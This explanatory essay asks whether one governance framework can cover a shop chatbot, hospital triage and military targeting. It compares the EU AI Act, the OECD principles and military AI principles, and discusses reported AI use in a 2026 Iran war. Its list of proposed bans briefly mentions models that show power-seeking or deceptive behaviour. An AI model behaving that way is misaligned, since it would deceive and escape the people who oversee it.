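# Can one governance framework cover both low-stakes and lethal uses of AI?

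## The question and the range of uses it covers

A governance framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of principles, binding requirements and oversight bodies that together determine how people may build and use AI systems. Existing frameworks cover different uses. The G20 group of large economies adopted general AI principles in 2019, and the US Department of Defense adopted principles for military AI in 2020. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force in August 2024, excludes military uses. There was still no global agreement on military AI when Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field for a Harvard Kennedy School study group in *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Lawyers, governments and AI researchers disagree on whether one framework could cover uses ranging from a shop's chatbot to software that helps choose whom to kill.

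The question is fairly new because AI programs used to do one job each. A program that planned an army's supply runs had little in common with one that recommended books. Mishra and colleagues date the change to 2017, when Google researchers published a design called the transformer. This design made it possible to build large models that learn broad patterns from huge amounts of data and that developers can adapt to many purposes. EU law calls them general-purpose models. Its definition, quoted in the guide *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models*, covers models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that developers can build into many different products. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT are well-known examples.

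General-purpose models are also dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications, as does plenty of older technology. In *Piercing the Veil*, Viveros Álvarez (2026) gives the example of the Starlink satellites, which normally bring broadband to civilians and have carried Ukrainian military communications. Viveros Álvarez, an international lawyer who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, considers AI different because private industry drives its development, whereas governments kept control of earlier disruptive technologies. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and later lifted the bans, so a defence ministry can now license much the same product as a shop can.

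### One model, three jobs

Suppose that a shop, a hospital and a military headquarters all license the same general-purpose model.

The shop uses the model to draft replies to customers. A wrong draft can leave a customer without a refund or waiting at home for a parcel that never comes. The loss is usually small, and the shop can put it right with an apology and a payment, but a wrong answer about nuts in a cake could kill someone. Ordinary consumer law governs the shop's dealings with its customers. If the model answers customers directly, the EU AI Act adds a duty to tell them they are dealing with an AI. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, traces that duty to the risk of impersonation or deceit.

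The hospital uses the model to rank patients waiting in its emergency department by urgency. A benefits office might use it similarly, to decide which unemployment claims a caseworker should handle first. The people at risk are those ranked too low. A patient with a missed heart attack may die. A claimant may go weeks without income and be evicted, which back payment will not undo. Nobody intends these harms, and a nurse or caseworker still formally makes the decision.

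EU law already treats both rankings as serious. The European Commission's official guidance page, *Essential Services*, lists both as "high-risk" uses, which carry heavier duties under the AI Act. The list includes systems that only set priorities, because the order of a queue affects who gets help when money or staff are short. In a recital to the Act, legislators explained that emergency systems "make decisions in very critical situations for the life and health of persons". Data protection law, anti-discrimination law and the claimant's right of appeal also apply. Not all of the high-risk duties are in force yet. When legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, they acknowledged that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

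The military headquarters uses the model to help rank possible targets. Military targeting systems already include commercial models. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence to generate targets, match them with munitions and assess the damage afterwards. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Anthropic had wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon then moved to other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September a senior official was comparing how Maven's users liked OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

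Accounts differ on how much the language model itself did. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, adds that the military reportedly also used AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) instead describes Claude as an add-on that helped operators work with Maven's other parts and made no targeting recommendations itself. If Defense One is right, a rule that covers only language models would miss the software that ranks the targets.

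Defense One also describes the process around the software. When a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to available weapons, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target.

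Software in this role is a decision-support system, meaning that it makes a recommendation and a person formally decides. The hospital's ranking tool is another example. The term is broad: *Algorithms of war* (2023), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, places software that recommends the best pizza alongside software that recommends plans of attack. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

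A bad recommendation in war can kill people, and that harm is irreversible. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. According to press accounts of a preliminary Pentagon inquiry, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and US military intelligence apparently missed the change. Press reports citing US officials also attribute the strike to ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026. It is therefore unclear how much AI contributed, since an out-of-date database could have led to the strike without it.

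The hospital's tool can kill, and most of what an army does with AI doesn't involve weapons, so these three jobs don't form a scale from civilian and harmless to military and deadly. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) list logistics, equipment maintenance and training among the military uses. They also found that states disagree about what "military" covers, since some armed forces police the streets, guard borders or bring relief after floods. The Pentagon runs a platform of general-purpose models for its own staff, and one official told Vincent that they refuse to look at any work that hasn't been through AI at least once. That official's staff use AI much as the shop does.

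### Law that prevents harm and law that permits some of it

The shop and the hospital operate under laws that try to prevent harm. Product-safety law makes manufacturers responsible for the safety of what they sell. Rights law protects people against discrimination, intrusion and unfair decisions. The EU AI Act combines the two, and one of its stated aims is "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". This kind of law tolerates some remaining risk, since no medical device is perfectly safe, but it never treats a patient's death as the purpose of the device.

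The military headquarters operates under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which allows soldiers to kill on purpose and limits whom they may kill and how. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
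- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions: attackers must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, or calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI confirm that these rules apply to AI as to any other means of warfare. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC added that the duty to comply falls on the people who use a system, not on the system itself.

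The two bodies of law differ on what it means for a tool to work well. A hospital ranking that works perfectly harms nobody, while a target ranking that works perfectly leads to deaths, and the law of armed conflict may accept some civilian deaths as long as they are not excessive. Supplying a warring party can also change a company's legal position in a way that supplying a shop does not. Technology companies are normally civilian objects, which armies may not attack, but the ICRC warns that a company's infrastructure can lose that protection if a warring party uses it to make an effective contribution to military action.

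The rules for civilian and military AI are not completely separate. In Resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to AI throughout its life cycle, and Viveros Álvarez argues that the protections of these two bodies of law are cumulative in wartime. The EU AI Act, however, excludes AI systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification" and whether the user is public or private (Recital 24). The same model can therefore fall outside the Act when it is put to military use, even if its code is unchanged. One reason EU legislators gave for the exclusion is that public international law already governs defence policy.

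### Three meanings of "single"

People who argue about a single framework may mean shared principles (the same values everywhere), shared requirements (the same binding duties) or shared authority (the same body that checks and enforces). Someone can consistently support one of these and reject another.

Principles are the easiest part of a framework to share. The US Department of Defense adopted five in 2020 (responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability), and a shop or a hospital could accept all of them. But agreement on principles may mean little in practice. Mishra and colleagues compared the principles of the United States, Britain, India and China and concluded that "this thin stratum of agreement obscures more than it reveals", because each state is likely to put the same words into practice differently. The same is probably true of different uses within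 one country. For a shop, traceability might mean keeping chat logs for a few months. For a hospital, it might mean being able to show a family why their father waited four hours. A military headquarters may keep equally careful records but never show them to bereaved families.

Someone can accept all five principles and still reject shared requirements. A duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system suits the shop and makes sense in the hospital, but no army will tell the people on its target list. Other duties could apply to all three, such as a rule that every user must test the model on realistic cases before relying on it.

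Who enforces a rule is a separate question from what the rule requires. A general might agree to the same testing rule as a hospital and still refuse to let a health inspector look through classified target data. One national agency could also enforce different rules for each field. States have so far avoided putting civilian and military AI under one international authority. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and confined both to the non-military domain.

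### Four positions and where they part

Supporters of one framework for all uses want the same binding rules to apply in civilian life and in war. Viveros Álvarez goes furthest, proposing bans that apply everywhere, graduated rules for less dangerous systems, and a central global body to verify and enforce both. One ban would cover generative AI in any safety-critical system, which might well rule out both the hospital's and the army's use of the model.

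Supporters of separate rules for war think military AI needs its own law and its own overseers. The US already has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for distinct rules for AI-powered weapons, even though their models often began in civilian research. Many governments seem to lean the same way. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Opinio Juris, 2026), an account of an informal exchange among states, describes a persistent view that military AI is a distinct domain, to be governed as such "if at all".

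Supporters of sector-by-sector regulation want no general AI law and would leave AI to the bodies that already oversee each field, such as medicines agencies and aviation authorities.

Supporters of a common core want a short set of duties that binds every user, plus further rules for each field. Persi Paoli and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that states refine existing AI principles, such as UNESCO's, for military use. But they propose sharing principles rather than binding duties, and the norms they would build on those principles are voluntary.

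The four camps part on five points:

1. Whether failures recur. If the fault that makes the model invent a delivery date also makes it misrank a patient or a target, one set of tests could catch it everywhere.
2. Whether human oversight works alike. A shop assistant reading a draft, a nurse with a full waiting room and an officer with hundreds of proposed targets are all "in charge" of the model, but they may not be equally able to catch its mistakes.
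3. Whether risks can be compared. A single risk scale has to find a place for a lost refund, a wrongly delayed treatment and a death that the law of armed conflict permits.
4. Whether civilian and military AI can be kept apart. Separate rules are hard to maintain if both sides buy the same model from the same company.
5. Who could check compliance. A shared authority needs inspectors whom armies will let in and whom the public will believe when the evidence is secret.

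## The case for one set of rules across all uses

Viveros Álvarez's case for a single framework starts from the premise, which most of its opponents accept, that existing international law already binds people who use AI. But Viveros Álvarez thinks lawyers can extend old rules only so far, and that governments have made the gaps worse by creating separate institutions for civilian and military AI.

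### Why two separate regimes might fail

Separate regimes work only if regulators can tell a civilian system from a military one. People can repurpose an AI system at any stage, from design to retirement. Once a developer publishes a model openly, anyone, including an armed group, can copy it across a border in moments. A regulator may correctly class a model as civilian at release, but that classification may be wrong a month later.

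Two regimes also invite forum shopping, which means picking whichever authority will be most lenient. A company that makes crowd-surveillance software, for example, might describe it as defence equipment to avoid civilian rules. Viveros Álvarez points to the military exclusion in the EU AI Act and to a guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which mentions "dual-use applications" without defining them. However, Viveros Álvarez names no developer that has done this, and the EU exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a system to both shops and armies must still meet the Act's requirements when selling to shops. The worry is more convincing for products that only security agencies buy.

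Governments and companies have been deliberately mixing civilian and military AI. China has pursued "military-civil fusion" since at least 2014. In 2024 Germany's research ministry proposed revising the policy that keeps universities out of military research. In June 2025 the US military made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels. Anyone who defends separate regimes as a way to keep civilian AI peaceful has to explain why they haven't done so. Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, go further and argue that the boundary has vanished. Viveros Álvarez's argument doesn't require a claim that strong, which would make it hard to explain why a shop should be allowed to use a chatbot.

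The gaps matter most in situations that are neither clearly war nor clearly peace, where Viveros Álvarez expects autonomous systems to be most common. Police and border guards can use the same equipment as soldiers, but a treaty about weapons in war may not cover them. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that many states welcomed UN consultations in New York in May 2025 as a chance to discuss autonomous weapons in law enforcement, because the main talks in Geneva focus on the law of armed conflict.

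Other supporters make a milder version of the argument. Staff of the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, writing in Opinio Juris about the UN's June 2026 exchange on military AI, start from principles that states have already accepted for AI in general, such as transparency and oversight. They favour tailored rules only where the military domain requires them, so defence ministries would have to justify each exception. Privacy International (2026) likewise wants states to stop using "defence" or "national security" as a blanket reason to escape regulation.

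The rights groups' best argument is that most decisions about a military system happen far from any battle, when someone collects data, buys software or tests it. If a ministry builds a target list from facial images that its cameras collected in peacetime, the people in those images had a right to privacy when the cameras recorded them, whether or not a war followed. The argument also applies to suppliers. Companies provide the models, the computing and the maintenance, yet delegates in June talked almost entirely about what states must do.

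### Bans, graduated rules and a central authority

Viveros Álvarez proposes binding rules for AI systems in every field, in two tiers. The first tier is a list of absolute bans, or red lines:

- fully autonomous weapons, and decision-support systems with no human oversight, whose use of violence is unpredictable
- generative AI in any safety-critical system
- AI in the research, development, authorisation or use of weapons of mass destruction
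- models that show power-seeking or deceptive behaviour, carry out cyberattacks autonomously or improve themselves recursively
- AI for mass surveillance.

The second tier would impose graduated duties and technical safeguards on lower-risk systems. A central, independent global body would set the boundaries, monitor compliance and enforce the rules.

Some of these bans would work equally well in a purely military treaty, since shops don't use autonomous weapons. The bans on mass surveillance, on generative AI in safety-critical systems and on certain dangerous models apply to both civilian and military uses, but they are also the hardest to define. The ban on generative AI could cover the shop's chatbot as well as the hospital's ranking tool, since a customer may ask whether a cake contains nuts, and a ban that broad would end many ordinary uses. Viveros Álvarez gives much less detail on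 the second tier, with no scale for grading systems and no sample duties. If the ban on generative AI were narrow, most of what the shop and the hospital do would probably fall in this tier.

A red line on autonomous weapons has powerful backing. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that "have the power and discretion to take human lives without human control". Both repeated the call for a binding instrument in May 2025, but at the end of that year states in the Geneva talks still disagreed on whether they needed new rules at all. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support in those talks for a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and limit the rest.

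This gives Viveros Álvarez only limited support. Guterres and the ICRC president asked for a treaty on one kind of weapon, and a state could sign it without accepting any rules about hospitals. Viveros Álvarez sees this problem and warns that separate initiatives like this one risk fragmentation. A better precedent for a rule that covers all uses comes from UNESCO (2021), the UN's education, science and culture agency, whose member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in general. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they agreed that people generally should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. A hospital and an army could both follow that rule, though the recommendation doesn't bind either of them.

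### What the published principles have in common

Supporters of one framework can also point to how much civilian and military bodies already agree on. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the G20 drew its own principles from it. *A Closer Look*, published by JAIC, the Pentagon's AI centre, sets out the US Defense Department's five principles, which cover both combat and non-combat functions. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares these with the six that NATO adopted in 2021.

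| Theme | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | UNESCO (2021) | US Defense Department (2020) | NATO (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Respect the rule of law and human rights | Anchor AI in human rights | No separate principle, but the department accepts the duty | Follow national and international law, including the law of armed conflict |
| Responsibility | People who build or run AI answer for its proper functioning, according to role and context | It must always be possible to attribute liability to humans | Staff use "appropriate" judgment and care, and remain responsible | Staff use "appropriate" judgment and care, with clear human responsibility |
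| Transparency | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and let those it harms challenge the output | Explainable systems, audits and impact assessments | Relevant staff understand the system, and methods are auditable | Explainable and traceable systems, with review and validation |
| Bias | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | Minimise unintended bias | Minimise unintended bias, including in data |
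| Reliability | Robust, secure and safe throughout the system's life | Safety and security | Defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | Defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life |
| Human control | People can override, repair or retire a harmful system | People keep life-and-death decisions, as a rule | Staff can switch off a misbehaving system | Staff can switch off a misbehaving system |

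The overlap extends beyond these four. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) compared 13 international initiatives, seven on military AI and six on AI more generally, and found the same themes in both groups, plus a seventh theme, the exchange of good practice. Their method was rough, since they judged each theme's importance partly by how many words it received.

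The widest gap is in the transparency row, where the two commitments are to different people. OECD members want people affected by an output to be able to challenge it, while the Pentagon promises understanding to its own "relevant personnel".

Voluntary principles are also easy to set aside. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as "blockers" to eliminate, in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Whatever becomes of the 2020 principles, this approach supports Viveros Álvarez's view that voluntary commitments are no longer enough.

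### Whether military principles add anything to existing law

Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, checked military AI principles one by one and found that several go further than the law of armed conflict. If they only restated that law, there would be little point in sharing them with hospitals.

The Pentagon's principle of governability, which covers the ability to switch a system off, is broader than the law. Liivoja gives the example of an AI system that tends to cause friendly fire. The system could be lawful, because no rule in the law of armed conflict protects soldiers from their own side, but it would fail the governability test. The principle of harm mitigation is also broader than the law. The legal duty to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm applies to attacks, while the principle covers accidents and malfunctions of any kind. The British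 defence ministry's principle of human-centricity goes even further, covering problems such as automation bias (people's tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence) and soldiers' loss of skills.

Other principles make explicit what is already implicit in the law. Soldiers have no legal duty to understand the physics of a bullet, but commanders must take constant care to spare civilians. Liivoja finds it hard to see how commanders could do so with a system that behaves unreliably or whose limits they don't understand.

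This is encouraging for a single framework. A hospital would also want much of what the principles add, such as reliable behaviour, an off switch and protection for the people who work with the system. But the principles add little on human involvement. Phrases like "appropriate levels of judgment and care" leave much unclear, and Liivoja suspects that nobody can write a more precise rule that would still be valid for all AI systems. If so, a general requirement of human oversight would have to stay vague.

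Liivoja also warns against putting a bare list of "-ilities" into a binding treaty, because the labels mix existing legal duties with ways of meeting them and with common sense. The same word can also have different meanings in different fields. In human rights law, "proportionality" means that the state may interfere with a right no more than its aim justifies. In the law of armed conflict, it is only the test for civilian harm in an attack. A treaty that required AI to be "proportionate" in every field would therefore hold an army and a police force to different rules.

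### From a shared principle to a shared requirement

Accountability appears in nearly every set of principles, so it is a good test of whether one set of rules can cover all uses. In the commentary on the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, its staff write that accountability, responsibility and liability differ, and mean different things across cultures and languages. They take accountability to mean an expectation that organisations will make their systems work properly and be able to show it, for example through records or audits. Liivoja finds that none of the military documents defines the term, and that they use it both for how far people must be involved in running a system and for who faces the consequences when it goes wrong.

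Suppose the model relies on an out-of-date record in all three places. The shop tells a customer that a cake has no nuts because the old recipe had none. The hospital ranks a patient too low after reading an old list of medicines. The headquarters puts a school on its target list because an old map shows a barracks there.

The customer can complain to the shop and, if the harm is serious, sue. The patient's family, a court or a health regulator can demand an explanation from the hospital. The officer who approved the strike answers to superior officers. International law requires states to prosecute people accused of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and to suppress other violations, for instance through administrative inquiries. But if the officer took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed the building was a barracks, the strike may have been lawful. In that case nobody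 is legally to blame for the children's deaths, and their parents will probably have no court to go to.

As with traceability, all three organisations could commit to accountability in good faith and mean different things by it. OECD members allowed for this when they wrote that people should be accountable "based on their roles, the context". That phrase lets the principle apply everywhere, but it doesn't specify who answers to whom.

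Some binding requirements would work in both a shop and a military headquarters. Each organisation could have to record which data the model used and who approved its output, and to investigate when someone suffers serious harm. Duties to the people affected are harder to carry over than these duties about how an organisation runs its system. The OECD's rule that affected people can challenge an output would not work in a military headquarters, and neither would the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

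The strongest candidate for a shared requirement is one on the company that made the model, because that company is the same in all three cases. A rule could require it to test for reliance on stale records and warn every customer about the fault. But Sweijs and Romansky found a general reluctance in the military initiatives to say where one party's responsibility begins. They expect states to adopt the principle of accountability fairly readily, but verification and enforcement to stay difficult until each party has specific criteria.

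### Whether one framework would militarise civilian AI or civilianise war

Many states reject this approach. In the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025), an Indian legal adviser told the UN Human Rights Council that humanitarian law, not human rights law, governs the military use of new technologies. The adviser argued that humanitarian law already balances humanitarian concerns against military necessity, so specialist weapons talks should deal with the subject. One fear is that a single framework would judge soldiers by rules meant for hospitals. Another is that a body built to police weapons would bring military secrecy and priorities into civilian regulation.

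Viveros Álvarez answers that the proposal links the two bodies of law without merging war and peace into one domain. It accounts for people using the same systems for both civilian and military purposes, but it neither "militarizes" civilian AI nor "civilianizes" military operations.

The reply is persuasive against India's claim about human rights law. The UN General Assembly has affirmed more than once that both bodies of law apply to military AI, and most delegations repeated the point in June 2026, according to Opinio Juris. The reply also works for the red lines on weapons, because a soldier who may not use a fully autonomous weapon may still kill lawfully by other means.

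The argument from dual use works less well for the graduated rules. The fact that people can use a technology in both war and peace doesn't mean they should follow the same rules in both. Armies and builders both use explosives, but under very different laws. Even with a single framework, someone would still have to decide whether a target-ranking tool that works as intended, and so contributes to lawful deaths, is more or less risky than a triage tool that sometimes fails.

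Viveros Álvarez served on the commission behind GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), which is guidance for military AI alone, and so may accept more specialised rules than the essay suggests. If the second tier allows such guidance, the proposal moves close to a common core with rules added for each field, and the question becomes how much belongs in the core.

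## The EU AI Act: one risk scale that stops at military use

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the closest law in force to the graduated rules that Viveros Álvarez calls for. It sorts AI uses into risk tiers, with heavier duties in the higher tiers, and the same tiers apply to shops, hospitals, schools, banks and police forces. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell AI systems there or if people there use the output. The Act does not cover military use, as much because of the limits of the EU's legal powers as because of the nature of war.

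Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work, as the shop and the hospital do. The Act also distinguishes a model, which is the trained core, from a system, which is the finished product built around it, such as a chatbot with its interface, instructions and links to company records.

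### How a use gets its tier

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk and minimal risk. Before assigning a system to a tier, a provider has to check that the Act applies. Software that only follows rules written by people is not legally an AI system. The Act also excludes military use, private use and research done before a product reaches the market.

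The provider then checks the prohibited practices in Article 5. The eight original bans cover:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with the same likely result
- social scoring, where a score for someone's behaviour or personality leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
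- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by face or body data to infer their race, politics, religion or sex life
- live face recognition by police in public places, except to find particular victims, stop specific threats such as terrorist attacks, or locate suspects of certain serious crimes.

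Legislators added two more bans in July 2026, on AI that generates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The maker of a general image tool breaks these bans only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce such images and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards.

A system that Article 5 does not prohibit may still be high-risk, by one of two routes. The first covers products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent check before sale. Since the 2026 amendments, components that only add convenience or improve performance no longer count, unless their failure would endanger someone. For aircraft, cars and, since 2026, machinery, the Act barely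 applies, and sector laws are supposed to absorb its requirements.

Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk by their purpose. It lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses count, so most AI in a school or a bank is not high-risk. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" for Annex III systems. Keeping a person in the loop does not change a system's tier, because human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems.

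The intended purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. Providers could easily abuse this definition if small print alone settled the purpose, so the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general tool as high-risk if its maker presents it as good for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't help a company whose advertising shows the tool ranking job applicants. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts.

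Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk tier even if its use is listed there. To qualify, the system must carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals can never qualify. The provider makes this judgment itself, but must document it and register the system in an EU database.

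Below the high-risk tier, Article 50 adds transparency duties. People must be told when they are dealing with a machine, generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, and users must disclose deepfakes. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. The Act imposes almost no obligations on other AI systems. All providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the 2026 amendments they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

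### Who must do what for a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system has the longest list of duties. It must:

- assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse
- train and test on relevant, representative data, as free of errors as possible
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging
- give deployers instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits
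- design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and make it accurate, robust and secure
- check the system against these requirements before sale, then monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents.

In most Annex III areas, the provider carries out the pre-sale check itself. Only biometric systems on that list may currently need an outside assessor.

As the deployer, a hospital must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell patients when it helps make decisions about them. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The hospital must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, so the out-of-date list of medicines in the previous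 section's example is probably its responsibility as well as the software company's.

Someone who adapts a general tool can take on the provider's duties. If the hospital buys a general chatbot and turns it into a triage tool, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the chatbot's original maker must then hand over documentation, give technical access and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". This is close to the duty to warn customers about a fault, which seemed the best candidate for a shared requirement. But the maker is exempt if it clearly specifies that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph still requires model suppliers to agree in writing with the high-risk provider on the information and help that the provider needs.

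### The separate track for general-purpose models

The tiers classify systems by purpose, which works badly for a model with no fixed purpose. Legislators therefore created separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. They must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training content.

Article 55 places further duties on the makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from very advanced capabilities that could spread widely through society. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and they must reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that line.

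These duties don't depend on how customers use the model. Its maker owes the same documentation whether they use it to answer complaints or rank patients, so this part of the Act comes closest to a rule for all domains.

### Which duties apply now

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 regulation that made the amendments described above. The legislators cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up authorities to supervise the rules.

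| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans and the AI literacy duty, which legislators have since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models (older models have until August 2027), and fines for banned practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans, and marking of output from generative systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
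| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

A company that breaks one of the Article 5 bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect.

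The delay will last longer for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, which are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a company that sells one copy of a triage tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. If the tool is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030, but a private hospital could lawfully use it for much longer.

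### The shop, the hospital and the headquarters

The shop's use of the model is on neither high-risk list, and the possibility that a wrong answer about nuts could kill a customer doesn't move it up a tier. If the model talks to customers directly, they must be told that it is an AI system, and the text it generates must carry a machine-readable mark. *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) lists chatbot responses among the content affected by the marking requirement. If an employee reads the drafts and sends them, customers don't have to be told about the AI.

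The hospital's ranking of patients and the benefits office's ranking of claims are both high-risk uses under Annex III. The hospital's use is high-risk even though a nurse makes the final decision. The exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to apply, since ranking patients by their health data looks like profiling. If the hospital's tool also counts as a medical device that needs an independent check, its provider follows the medical-device procedure, which also covers the AI requirements. The European Commission doesn't treat benefits software as high-risk if it only recommends which official should handle a claim.

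The Act assigns no risk tier to the headquarters' military use. It therefore imposes fewer duties for a tool that helps choose whom to kill than for a shop's chatbot, although the law of armed conflict still binds the people who use the military tool.

### What "exclusively" military means

Paragraph 3 of *Article 2*, in the consolidated text, excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as companies or governments supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, which explains the article, indicates that each use of a system is covered or excluded according to its purpose. A single civilian customer would therefore not bring a system's military uses under the Act, though "exclusively" might suggest that if read alone.

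| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a targeting system only to armies | No |
| An army lends that system to the police or a relief agency, even temporarily | Yes, and the borrower must make sure the system complies |
| A company sells one face-recognition system to police forces and intelligence agencies | The company must comply, but the agencies' national security use stays outside |
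| A company sells a chatbot to shops, and an army adapts it for targeting | The company must comply for the shops, but the army's use stays outside |

The Act applies to a company that sells a dual-use system but not to an army that uses it. The law firm Taylor Wessing is therefore only partly right that the Act will apply in "any dual-use scenario".

The exemption depends only on purpose, so a private contractor doing intelligence work for a government can be exempt. A defence ministry may be covered when it uses AI to rank applicants for an ordinary office job, because employment is one of the Annex III areas, but neither the article nor the recital settles whether staffing a ministry is a defence purpose.

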